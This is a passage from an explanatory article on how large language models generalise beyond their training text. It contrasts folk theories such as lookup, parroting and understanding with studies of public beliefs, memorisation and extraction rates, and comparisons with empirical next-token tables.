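# Folk and scientific theories of how large language models generalise beyond their training text

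## What does it mean to generalise beyond the training text?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that continues text. Its builders start with a neural network, a mathematical function with millions to trillions of adjustable numbers, and fit those numbers to a very large collection of documents. The model can then answer questions, translate, write code and solve puzzles, and it often succeeds on questions that appear nowhere in the collection. Researchers call this generalisation. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, reviewed 449 papers from natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds such programs, and found little agreement about what good generalisation looks like. Much of the difficulty arises because a question can be new in its wording, its structure, the task it sets or the fact it asks for, and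 people easily mistake evidence about one kind of newness for evidence about the others.

### How a model learns from text

Before training, a program called a tokeniser cuts the documents into tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (Zhang, Gotti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Manifesto", which one tokeniser splits into "Man", "if" and "esto". The network takes in a sequence of tokens and returns a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax then turns these scores into probabilities for the next token, which add up to one.

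Training improves that list. At each position in a text the model predicts the next token, the training program compares the prediction with the token that really comes next, and a procedure called gradient descent nudges the adjustable numbers, known as weights, in whichever direction would have made the error smaller. Lecture slides from Vassar College (2025) class this as self-supervised training, because the text itself supplies the right answers and nobody has to write them. The error has a standard measure, the cross-entropy loss. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and weights $\theta$ it is

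$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 at that position (with natural logarithms), and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. Nothing in the formula refers to truth, meaning or rules.

Wiegmann, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2024) write in their lecture notes, *Large Language Models*, that a model learns the distribution of continuations for a sequence of tokens if it sees enough cases of that sequence with different continuations. The web supplies a vast number of cases for "thank you very", but probably none for a forty-word question about the terms of somebody's lease, so the model's answer to that question has to come from how training on other texts changed the same weights. The competing explanations try to account for how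 this happens.

This first and largest stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. A base model continues text in the manner of its sources, so it may follow a question with another question instead of an answer. Developers therefore add post-training, which uses instructions paired with good responses, people's preferences between responses, or answers that a program can check. Fine-tuning is the general term for training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses that post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a filter to an unchanged model. A finding about a base model may therefore not hold for the chatbot that a company makes from it.

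Once training ends, the weights stay as they are. The user supplies a prompt, the model returns its probabilities, and a sampling program picks one token, appends it and runs the model again. Yet the prompt alone can change what the model does. Take these three lines:

```
Lisbon → Portugal
Nairobi → Kenya
Lima →
```

A capable model continues with "Peru". If the first two lines end in 6 and 7 instead, the model should continue the same third line with 4, the number of letters in "Lima". The model's weights are the same in both cases. This is in-context learning, a change in behaviour that comes from examples or instructions in the prompt. The unstated rule behind the examples, here naming the country or counting the letters, is called the latent task.

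### Four senses of "beyond"

The easiest kind of novelty to measure is a new string, a sequence of words or tokens that occurs nowhere in the training data. New strings are common. Zhang and colleagues searched a training corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens, excluding its books, for the token sequences in three sets of test questions. In NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, 21.1% of the four-token sequences and 44.4% of the five-token sequences never occurred in the searched text. In the other two sets, 32.0% and 24.8% of the five-token sequences were missing. Even ordinary sequences were missing, such as "asked king to send him".

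*How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) found that most of the sequences of five or more words generated by the models it tested were absent from their training data. Compared with human-written test text, the models' output had a smaller share of new two- and three-word sequences but a larger share of new sequences longer than six words.

The counts rule out a model that can only match long sequences it has stored. They don't establish the broader conclusion Zhang and colleagues draw, that models must generalise by composition far more often than people assume. A very simple mechanism, such as a table of which word tends to follow each pair of words, will also produce sentences that nobody has ever written, though most of them will be bad.

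A string can also be new while its content is old. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, measure distance in meaning instead. An embedding function $\phi$ turns each text into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors, and the novelty of an output $y$ is its distance from the closest document $d$ in the training corpus $\mathcal{C}$:

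$$\min_{d \in \mathcal{C}} \bigl(1 - \cos(\phi(y), \phi(d))\bigr).$$

A close paraphrase of a training document scores low for novelty on this measure, though a count of long word sequences would make it look almost wholly original. By this measure, SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models with public training data, drew on that data over much longer stretches than earlier word-matching studies had reported. Davydov and colleagues point out that nonsense also scores as novel, so when they compare novelty across tasks such as school mathematics, they count only outputs that pass a check for correctness.

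When the novelty lies in a new combination of known parts, correctness is already part of the definition. Hupkes and colleagues describe compositional generalisation as the ability to recombine elements learned earlier so that new inputs made from them lead to the right outputs. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), a paper on step-by-step reasoning, illustrates this with a letter puzzle. One operation replaces each letter with the letter thirteen places further on, which turns APPL into NCCY. Another moves the first letter to the end, which turns NCCY into CCYN. If the training data contain each operation alone and the test asks for one after the other, only the combination is new. A request for a limerick about double-entry bookkeeping is an everyday counterpart. If the training data contain neither operation, the test measures something other than compositional generalisation.

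When a prompt defines a new task, the rule is new even if the inputs are familiar. Suppose a prompt pairs "tulip" with 7, "hammer" with 2 and "daisy" with 7, and then ends with "spanner". The model has to infer from the prompt alone that flowers get a 7 and tools a 2. It can be hard to establish whether a task is new. A prompt that pairs countries with their capitals may not define a new task, for example, because such lists almost certainly occur in any large web corpus. Hupkes and colleagues noted in 2022 that studies of in-context learning rarely examined how the test related to the training data.

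Finally, a model may reach a conclusion that no document states. For example, the training data might include a timetable showing that the only ferry to an island sails on Tuesdays, and a separate diary whose author came to the island by ferry in the week of Monday 3 June. No document gives the date she arrived. If a model answers "Tuesday 4 June" with neither document in its prompt, it has combined facts that appeared only in its training data. This is called out-of-context reasoning.

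A model can generalise in one of these senses without doing so in another. In the ferry case, "Tuesday" is a conclusion that no document states, even though the word itself is common in training text. A fluent paraphrase of an encyclopedia article is new only as a string. A model could also manage the code for flowers and tools but fail to connect the timetable with the diary, because the evidence for the code is in the prompt, while the timetable and diary are only in the weights. An original limerick therefore refutes only one reading of "language models cannot go beyond their training data", and the claim might still be true of conclusions that no document states.

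### Folk theories and scientific accounts

Most people who use a language model have some idea of how it answers, such as that it looks things up, repeats what it has read, or understands. Lin, who classifies six common misconceptions of this kind, calls these ideas folk theories, meaning intuitive, informal and often partial explanations that people use to make sense of a technology and decide how to act towards it.

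For Lin, "folk" describes the mode of explanation, and a researcher can hold an informal account and a technical one side by side. A machine learning professor who casually remarks that a model "just interpolates" has offered a folk theory. *The Algorithm and the User* (DeVito, Hancock and colleagues, 2018) collects four definitions from research on how people understand social media feeds, one of which limits folk theories to non-professionals. Lin's usage is better because experts do have folk theories. *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists* (2006), by the philosopher of science and technology Arie Rip, gives an example. Nanotechnologists and policy makers had watched the impasse over genetically modified food and concluded that their own field would face the same unless people acted differently. They based this theory of public reaction largely on one case. Formal training does not remove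 such ideas. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, even professional astronomers take longer to verify a statement when the scientific picture of orbits conflicts with the everyday picture that has the earth at the centre.

A folk theory may well be true. A scientific account also specifies something to measure and a result that would count against it, and somebody has checked for that result. Take the folk theory that a model knows whatever it has read often. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of it on models whose training corpus is public. They measured how often the token sequences in a question appear in that corpus, and hypothesised that questions made of frequent sequences draw fewer false answers. Finding no relationship would have counted against the hypothesis, but they found a weak one. For general factual questions, frequency separated correct from false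 answers with a score of about 0.6, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation, and the model's own confidence in its answer did better. When the answer was in a passage supplied with the question, the question's frequency made no measurable difference. The test may understate how well the theory holds, because counts of exact strings miss every paraphrase. Still, how often a model has read the words in a particular question is a poor explanation of why it answers that question correctly.

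Few accounts of language models have been checked even this much, and a mathematical explanation can be as wrong as an informal one. Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026) judge in their survey of the theory, *Beyond the Black Box*, that understanding lags far behind the engineering and that people still have to treat the models largely as black boxes.

### Three tests

Does the claim predict behaviour on unseen inputs? Anyone can fit a story to outputs that are already on the table. The traditional check in machine learning splits a dataset at random, trains the model on one part and tests it on the other, so that both parts come from the same distribution, with the same probability for each kind of text. Hupkes and colleagues cite many models that scored very well under this arrangement and then stumbled when the test texts differed in genre, ran longer or combined familiar parts in unfamiliar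 ways. A more demanding check makes the distributions differ on purpose, so that

$$p(x_{\text{train}}, y_{\text{train}}) \neq p(x_{\text{test}}, y_{\text{test}}),$$

where $x$ is an input and $y$ its correct output. Inputs unlike anything in training are out of distribution. With most commercial models outsiders cannot search the training data, and the claim that an input was unseen then rests on its date or its oddity, which is a good deal weaker than a search.

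Researchers can test a proposed mechanism by changing it and checking whether the behaviour changes too. Prediction alone cannot separate a cause from something correlated with it. For example, well-known people appear in more documents than obscure ones, and probably in more varied and more careful documents too, so a link between frequency and accuracy does not establish the cause. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own correlations. Gan and colleagues describe a study that tested a cause of memorisation, which means storing particular training texts rather than a rule that covers unseen cases. The researchers in that study suspected that attackers could extract private text from models mainly because the training data repeated it. They removed the repeated sequences and retrained the models, and the privacy risk fell significantly. Other experimenters disable one component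 of a trained network and check whether the ability disappears.

A result from toy transformers may not hold in pretrained language models. The transformer is the network design behind nearly all current language models, and retraining a large one for every hypothesis costs too much. Researchers therefore often use toy transformers, small networks of the same design trained from scratch on artificial data. In a task like the letter puzzle, an experimenter can know exactly which combinations occurred in training and what the right answer to every test is. But the toy is trained on nothing else, while a model pretrained on the web has been trained on ciphers, word games and programming exercises. The pretrained model may solve the puzzle in a different way, or fail at it for reasons that never arise in the toy. An ability in a toy transformer shows that the design permits it, but finding out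 whether a pretrained model works the same way requires running the experiment on that model, preferably with the same intervention.

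## What do people think a language model does with a new question?

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults what an AI system does when it responds to a prompt. Of the four options, 45% chose looking up the exact answer in a database. Another 28% chose guessing which words should come next from learned patterns, which is the best description of the four. A further 21% said the system follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a person in the background writes each reply. The education researcher Mishra (2026) took these shares from the pollsters' public dataset in *How do people think AI works?*.

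The survey has a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points, so sampling error cannot explain the gap between the two leading answers, though the wording might explain some of it. The four shares add up to 100%, so people with no view either picked an answer anyway or were not counted, and "database" is a familiar word to anyone who has used a computer. "Guessing" is unflattering for a system that is often right, and may have put off some respondents who knew roughly how language models work.

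Some of the 45% may have been thinking of the product rather than the model. Lin separates three places where a chatbot can hold information: the weights, the current prompt (including anything the product has added to it), and external stores such as logs, documents and search indexes. Many chatbots now search the web and paste what they find into the prompt. That step is a lookup, but the model still composes the reply token by token.

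The same survey asked how AI systems learn to write. In response, 39% said that the systems read huge amounts of text, 33% that programmers wrote down rules for writing, and 23% that people typed in answers to millions of questions. So at least 11% of the sample thought that the system had read huge amounts of text but did not think that it predicts words. Perhaps they think it recalls what it has read.

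Using a chatbot seems to teach people very little about this, perhaps because a fetched answer and a generated one look the same on the screen. Among regular users, 27% picked next-word guessing and 44% picked the database, almost the same as in the whole sample. At the time of the survey, 42% of respondents had never used a chatbot. Use has since spread, and Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of US adults now use chatbots and about a quarter use them daily. But if regular users were no better informed in 2025, there is little reason to expect wider use alone to have corrected the misunderstanding.

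Mishra worries that people who think a chatbot takes its answers from a database will trust it too much, because they take its output for verified facts. This looks doubtful as a general rule. A poll by Quinnipiac University (2026) found that only 21% of Americans think they can trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, a share that had hardly changed in a year. Assuming both polls describe the same public, these people would make up fewer than half of the 45% who believe in the database, even if all of them believed in it. Many people therefore seem to believe that chatbots use a database but consider it unreliable.

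The theory probably misleads people more about invented answers. A search that finds no match normally returns no results, so people who think the model is searching have no reason to expect a fluent answer when none was stored. Researchers call these invented answers hallucinations. Only 51% of the Searchlight sample knew that generative AI makes things up. Another 21% thought "hallucination" meant that the system creates images in its mind, and 18% thought it meant that too many questions had overwhelmed the system. Chatbot users did no better than non-users (49% against 52%).

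### What users say in their own words

Interviews can turn up ideas that a poll leaves out. For *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 chatbot users about privacy and had them draw what happens between a question and a reply. Eight described what the researchers call a "super searcher". One of these expected the system to break her question down, search a database for keywords and then "try to combine the answer". Six described a model that produces each word in turn from the question and the words already written, which the researchers call a "stochastic parrot". Four offered no real mechanism, and one of them spoke of "some kinds of magic I don't know".

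If a chatbot can only find exact answers, it should fail on a question that nobody has answered before. A super searcher that can also combine what it finds could answer some new questions. It could work out when the ferry passenger reached her island, for example, by combining the timetable with the diary. Many of the 45% in the Searchlight survey might have described something like this if the form had allowed it, so the survey doesn't show how many Americans think a chatbot can only answer questions somebody has already answered.

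Of the 19 participants, nine had technical backgrounds. Six of these nine described word-by-word generation, two had the "magic" picture and one had the super searcher picture. None of the other ten participants described word-by-word generation. The interviews are useful for the variety of beliefs they revealed, but 19 people are too few to show how common each belief is.

One participant without technical training noticed that ChatGPT's answers improved a good deal during a single conversation, and concluded that her messages were shaping a personal version of the model. Her observation was sound, but in-context learning produces this effect without a personal version. Lin lists six misconceptions, including the participant's explanation and its opposite, the belief that a chatbot retains nothing.

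Li, Kim and Lou (2026) ran focus groups with laypeople for *Into the black box* and found that people often build their theories by trying things out on the chatbot and reasoning from what happens. Users also interpret terms they have heard, such as "machine learning", and draw analogies to familiar objects. A term like "learning" makes the mistake above easy to make, because a person who learns something in a conversation still knows it the next day.

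Beliefs about a chatbot's mind are fairly easy to shift. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 470 US adults without specialist knowledge were randomly assigned to watch no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes long, that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Participants then rated how far such models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired. Those who saw the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups, and a second experiment with 604 people nine months later found the same effect. The machine and tool videos barely changed the ratings, but in the second experiment people who saw the machine video were less likely to rely on logically inconsistent answers.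 The ratings are only loosely connected with what people expect a model to get right, since a capacity like feeling tired has little to do with answering a new question. They do suggest that people often pick up the belief that "it understands" from how others talk about the technology.

### Slogans and the truth in them

Journalists, critics and researchers tend to pick up their folk theories as slogans. Lin notes that several of these began as more specific arguments. "Stochastic parrots" was shorthand for a broad critique of the models' scale, the origin of their data and the harms of synthetic text. The claim that models stitch words together without reference to meaning was only one part of that critique. "Bullshit generators" borrowed the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical sense of "bullshit", which is indifference to truth, and a speaker who is indifferent to truth may still be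 right most of the time.

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT a "blurry jpeg of all the text on the Web". A JPEG is an image file that discards detail to save space. In a passage that the software developer Willison (2023) quotes, Chiang argues that the model retains much of the web's information, but that anyone looking for an exact sequence won't find it. His analogy contradicts the belief that the model is a database of exact answers, and Willison uses it to warn against treating a chatbot as a search engine. However, people now repeat the phrase to mean that the model merely stores the web.

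Four of Lin's six misconceptions concern how a model gets from its training text to a new answer, and Lin finds some truth in each. Lin accepts that "just autocomplete" and "stochastic parrots" reflect how developers train base models, which is to predict the next token, but objects that a training objective does not settle what the finished system can do. Lin's evidence is GeneGPT, a model connected to online genomics databases. It scored 0.83 on a test where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. This is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses the finished system, but a much weaker reply to the claim about generalisation, because the databases supplied facts that the model lacked.

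"The average of the internet" is true in so far as pretraining fits a model to whatever is common in its text. But the model learns a probability for each continuation, and these do not blend into one middling reply. Suppose that after "My favourite colour is" the probabilities are 0.5 for blue, 0.3 for green and 0.2 for red. No colour is the average of those. What the user sees depends on the sampling program, which usually has a setting called temperature, $\tau$, that turns each probability $p_i$ into

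$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}.$$

At $\tau = 1$ the program picks red in a fifth of its replies. At $\tau = 0.5$ it picks red in about a tenth and blue in two thirds, and as $\tau$ approaches zero every reply is blue. Lin attributes most bland output to such choices and to post-training that favours generic phrasing. The prompt also matters, since the same question may get a different answer if it is written like a physics paper than if it is written like a forum post.

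Some evidence still supports the slogan. Lin cites a study in which stories written with a model's help seemed more creative individually but resembled each other more. Lin's best examples of departure from the average also rely on more than a language model. FunSearch, which discovered new mathematical constructions, pairs a language model with a program that scores its proposals, and Lin grants that the novelty arises from the guided search.

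The slogan "it just memorises" is partly true, because a model compresses its training text and sometimes reproduces passages word for word. Lin holds that most output recombines patterns from many sources and that the amount of copying needs to be measured. The last two slogans, that models think like humans and that they understand nothing, both start from the fact that models perform many tasks competently without bodies or human lives. Lin proposes distinguishing functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the human, experiential kind. The distinction is useful here because an experimenter can test functional understanding by asking questions.

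Lin's taxonomy is a conceptual analysis that draws on other people's evidence and includes no new experiments. Whether a statement counts as a misconception depends on accepting Lin's simplified model of these systems. The list also does not measure how many people believe each item in the strong form that Lin criticises.

### How people extrapolate from one answer to the next

Many users probably judge how a chatbot will handle a new question from what they have seen it get right, rather than from an idea of how it works. In spring 2024, Rismanchian, Babar and Doroudi (*GenAI-101*, 2025) asked 568 US undergraduates how likely a chatbot was to succeed at 17 tasks, and they ran each task five times on three popular chatbots. Most students overestimated the chatbots more often than they underestimated them. When the task was to find five words with two a's each, such as "again", 84% of the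 students thought success very likely, but the chatbots tended to offer words like "banana", which has three.

Newer models may well pass that test. The students' expectation is more interesting than the failure. They seem to have assumed that the chatbot, like a person who can write a decent essay, could count the letters in a word. Students who scored higher on a quiz about generative AI overestimated the chatbot less. Frequent users scored somewhat higher on the quiz, but among students with equal scores, frequent users overestimated it slightly more. These are correlations, but they fit the Searchlight finding that people learn little from use alone.

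Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, give this kind of extrapolation a name and a notation. A person sees how a model $f$ answers one question, $x'$, and then has some degree of belief that it will answer another question, $x$, correctly. They write this belief as $b(x \mid x', f)$ and call the rule that produces it the human generalisation function. It matters because people decide what to use a model for on the strength of such beliefs. If $h(x \mid f)$ is the share of a user's questions that are question $x$, and $t(x, f(x))$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model's success rate in that user's hands is

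$$\sum_x h(x \mid f)\, t(x, f(x)).$$

A more capable model can do worse on this measure. Suppose one model answers every arithmetic question correctly and can do nothing else. A second model answers every arithmetic and multivariable calculus question correctly, but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. After some experiments, a user decides that the first model can only do arithmetic, uses it only for that, and gets no wrong answers. The same user sees the second model solve advanced problems, concludes that it can do mathematics, and uses it for all three subjects. If the questions are split equally among the subjects, a third of the answers are wrong.

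Vafa and colleagues ran an online survey to find out how people extrapolate. Participants first estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly. They then saw a model's answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey never named the model. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard collections. Fifty-seven were subjects from MMLU, which resembles a set of exams in fields from law to mathematics, and 22 were tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, whose makers chose tasks that are difficult for language models.

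In a pilot with random pairs of questions, most answers did not change anyone's mind. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small and older language model, to pick pairs that would, and they used more of those pairs as the survey went on. In the final set of 18,972 examples, people changed their minds much more often than they would in ordinary use.

People extrapolated in consistent ways. Given the text of the two questions and whether the model had got the first one right, BERT scored 0.81 (0.5 is guesswork) at predicting whether a participant's belief would change. Predictions based only on whether the first answer was right scored 0.60. Mistakes also influenced people more than successes did. The predicted chance of a change of mind averaged 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one.

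People's expectations of a language model can be consistent and still be wrong. Meta's Llama 2 correctly worked out which position Claire was playing after several footballers had swapped places, but then failed an almost identical question about Alice. People who saw the first answer had become more confident that the model would get the second question right, which would have been a sensible inference about another person.

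The best-known finding of the study concerns costly mistakes. For each model Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's beliefs matched its answers, with the formula

$$\ell_\alpha(y, b) = yb + \alpha(1-y)(1-b),$$

where $y$ is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it does not, $b$ is the person's belief that it will, and $\alpha$ sets how much wrong answers count. They then rescaled the average to run from 0 to 1. A user with a given $\alpha$ relies on the model only when $b$ is at least $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 1$ that threshold is 50%, and GPT-4 had the best score of eight models, 0.569. With a threshold of 99%, which suits a user for whom errors are very expensive, GPT-4 had the worst, 0.379, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, had the best, 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can induce false confidence.

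The mechanism is plausible, since a model that answers more questions correctly gives people more reason to expect success on the ones it will miss. But the evidence for a reversal is thin. The gap is 0.013, it is based on 500 sampled pairs of questions for each model, and the beliefs are BERT's estimates of what people would think. At the 99% threshold, almost the whole score comes from questions the model gets wrong, so the score is close to one minus the average belief that the model would answer those questions correctly. This implies that people would give GPT-4 about a 62% chance on the questions it fails and Alpaca about 61%. It is more striking that both figures are so high than that they differ. The ranking also may not hold for current models and users, because the models date from 2023 or earlier and Vafa and colleagues expect people to extrapolate differently as they gain experience.

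### Turning the theories into predictions

People who think that models parrot can attribute any success to a pattern in the training text, and people who think that models understand can dismiss any failure as a slip. The table below therefore pairs the strict form of each folk theory with a prediction that could turn out to be false. Looser forms are of little use here. For example, the theory that a model is a super searcher predicts very little if the searcher can combine documents in any way.

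The table includes one theory about training, the common idea that a model starts out copying and steadily comes to understand as it trains on more text. Testing this requires copies of the model that its developers saved at different stages. The other four theories are about a finished model, and testing them fairly requires switching off web search and other tools.

| Folk theory | What it predicts | A result that would count against it |
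|---|---|---|
| Lookup: the model fetches a stored answer | It succeeds only where the training text contains the answer | It reliably adds pairs of random fifteen-digit numbers whose sums appear nowhere in its training text |
| Parrot: the model joins words that often occur together, and follows no rule | Accuracy collapses when a problem keeps its logic but swaps familiar words for invented ones | It draws conclusions about "daxes" and "wugs" as reliably as about dogs and mammals |
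| Average of the internet: the model returns the most common view | Where most training texts give a wrong answer, so does the model, whatever the prompt and temperature | It regularly gives the right answer to questions that most of its training texts get wrong |
| Human-like understanding: the model's abilities hang together as a person's do | If it solves a problem, it also solves easier and reworded versions | It solves a problem and fails a version that any person who solved the first would find just as easy, as Llama 2 did with the footballers |
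| Steady growth: copying gradually gives way to understanding | As training goes on, copying declines and accuracy on unseen cases rises bit by bit | Accuracy on unseen cases jumps suddenly or falls back, or copying increases along with it |

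## Are answers copied or looked up from the training text?

The strict version of the lookup theory is that a model's weights are a table that pairs stretches of training text with whatever came next. Researchers can build that table for any model whose training text is public and compare the table's predictions with the model's. Chiang's "blurry jpeg" is a looser version in which the stored text has lost detail. To test this version, researchers have to work out how much text the weights could hold.

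### A perfect lookup table

Take a context $c$, which is all the text so far, and a possible next token $t$. The empirical next-token distribution is the share of the occurrences of $c$ in the training data $\mathcal{D}$ that $t$ follows:

$$p_{\text{emp}}(t \mid c) = \frac{\operatorname{count}(c + t,\ \mathcal{D})}{\operatorname{count}(c,\ \mathcal{D})}.$$

Suppose "the ferry sails on" occurs ten times in a corpus, seven times before "Tuesday" and three times before "Friday". The formula gives "Tuesday" 0.7, "Friday" 0.3 and every other token zero. Training pushes a model towards exactly these numbers. If the model gives "Tuesday" a probability of $q$ and "Friday" the rest, its average loss over the ten cases is

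$$-0.7\log q - 0.3\log(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $q = 0.7$, where it comes to 0.61. An even split costs 0.69, and a more confident 0.9 for "Tuesday" costs 0.76. The same argument applies to every context, so a network that could give any probabilities at all to any context would reach the lowest possible training loss by reproducing the table.

If a context never occurred, both counts are zero and the fraction is undefined. Training doesn't settle what the model should do in that case either, because the loss only scores contexts from the training data. One fix is to drop words from the front of the context until the remainder occurs in the training text, but usually very little remains. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) reports that for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the longest match was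 five tokens or fewer in about 89% of cases. Questions about the tallest mountain in the world and the longest river in the world might both end with the five tokens "the world? Answer:", so a table would have the same entry for both.

The same researchers followed Pythia, a family of small open models, through pretraining. The models' agreement with these short-context statistics rose and then levelled off or fell slightly, while their accuracy on TriviaQA kept improving. A closer match to short word patterns therefore cannot explain the later gains.

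Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, compared the full table with Pythia models, which were trained on a public, searchable collection of text called the Pile. Izzo measured disagreement by total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if they have no token in common. For 20% of the contexts in the sample, the distance was at most 0.0056, almost perfect agreement. Most of the closest matches are templates and code. One of them, a full stop followed by a blank line and "A:", occurs 7.2 million times in the Pile and almost always continues the same way.

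This does not show that a lookup table accounts for a fifth of ordinary text, because Izzo's sample gave common contexts far more weight than they have in normal reading. Izzo drew equal numbers of contexts from groups defined by length and frequency. Most contexts of 20 tokens or more occur only once in the Pile, so a random sample would have contained few others.

The model and the table disagree almost completely on some of the remaining contexts, most of which are rare. "There are some pretty serious challenges, like" occurs once, so the table gives the single recorded continuation a probability of 1. The largest Pythia model, which has 12 billion parameters (weights), made a prediction about as uncertain as an even choice among 470 tokens. The model's prediction is more sensible, since many words could come next. Rarity doesn't explain every mismatch, however. A fragment of program code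 that declares a private text variable occurs 14,151 times, followed by many different names, and the distance there was still 0.79. Among frequent contexts, the more varied the real continuations were, the worse the model matched them.

Another of Izzo's results is hard to reconcile with the idea that models store a literal record of their training text. Pythia's training program cut the Pile into blocks and scored only predictions from contexts that began at the start of a block. Yet the models' predictions matched counts from the whole Pile better than counts from the scored contexts. Izzo attributes part of this difference to noise, because the whole Pile supplies about 2,000 times as many cases. But agreement hardly changed when Izzo moved the block boundaries by 1 token or by 1,024, so the predictions were not specific to the contexts scored in training.

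Pythia models are small and old by current standards, the developers set the starting weights of the two largest ones incorrectly, and Izzo examined only one next token at a time. A more important limitation is that all the contexts came from the training data, where the lookup theory is most likely to succeed. The comparison therefore cannot explain how a model answers a question that is not in that data.

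### How much text do models reproduce?

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorisation from extraction, which people often confuse. A model has memorised a text if its weights hold that text in some form, and somebody has extracted the text if the model outputs it. Researchers usually infer memorisation from extraction, and they usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, because shorter matches may be common phrases or come from the prompt.

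*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) cites a control experiment from *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) that supports this threshold. The experiment tested whether OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion parameters, could produce the next tokens of a passage. With ten tokens, it succeeded on passages from outside its training data about 24% as often as on passages from inside it. With 50 tokens, it succeeded on 0.02% of outside passages and 0.74% of training passages.

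In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on deduplicated web text and prompted them with the first half of 64-token sequences. As the training set grew, the models completed a smaller share of the training sequences, until the rate was almost the same as for sequences that were not in the training set. In that setting, even a correct 32-token completion is no evidence of copying.

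Barmina and colleagues then measured how often models reproduce training text when no one is trying to make them do so. They used three open base models: Comma, a version of Comma trained further on mostly Danish text, and OLMo 3. They sampled ten outputs for each of 1,000 prompts and searched the full training corpus for every output. They removed any ordinary prompt that occurred in the corpus as a whole sentence. The ranges below cover four pairings of model and corpus.

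| What the model received | Outputs containing at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| An unseen sentence similar to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| Nothing | 1.9–41.4% |

More than 99% of the outputs prompted with an everyday sentence contained no long copied passage. Prompting with the opening of a training document, a standard extraction method, made such passages considerably more common, but the models reproduced the document's true next 50 tokens in only 1.0–2.2% of cases. Most of the long matches came from other documents.

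The highest figure, 41.4%, is for OLMo 3 with no prompt. Of the 100 matching outputs that the researchers inspected for that setting, 72 were coding exercises and code. Comma mostly produced licences, code and page templates. Lookup is a nearly correct description of how a model reproduces a standard software licence, because the corpus repeats the wording many times and any other wording would be wrong. But models can also reproduce text that isn't repeated, since 6.6% of Comma's unprompted outputs contained a passage that occurs only once in the corpus.

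These results are for base models, and post-training could raise or lower the rates. The search also misses paraphrases, and the prompts were not a sample of what real users type. A user who names a famous book may well get more copied text than one who supplies an everyday sentence.

A model's weights can contain the text of famous books. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. The clearest exception was *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Given the book's first few words, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters produced the rest almost word for word. Someone who tested only this book would wrongly conclude that language models work like a database of their training text.

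Measurement choices can produce the same impression. Another 2026 paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, reports that fine-tuned commercial models can reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. The researchers gave a model detailed summaries of short excerpts, sampled 100 outputs for each, and marked a word in the book as covered if any output shared a run of five words with the book at that point. Cooper objects that five words are far too few, that the summaries can leak the book's own phrases, and that the paper has no control to show how many matches would arise anyway. The objection is convincing for the coverage figure, but it does not apply to the paper's other finding, that some outputs matched hundreds of consecutive words. Cooper accepts that finding as genuine extraction.

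### How much could the weights hold?

Morris and colleagues estimated storage capacity by training small models on random sequences. They drew each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each one carried $\log_2 2048 = 11$ bits of information and no rule could help to predict it. A model can only do better than chance on such data by storing it. For $N$ sequences of $S$ tokens from a vocabulary of $V$, the amount stored is

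$$M = NS\log_2 V - \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl(-\log_2 p_\theta(x_i)\bigr),$$

where $p_\theta(x_i)$ is the probability that the trained model gives to sequence $x_i$. The first term is the information in the data. The second is the number of bits somebody would still need to write the data down with the model's help. As the researchers added sequences, $M$ rose and then stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

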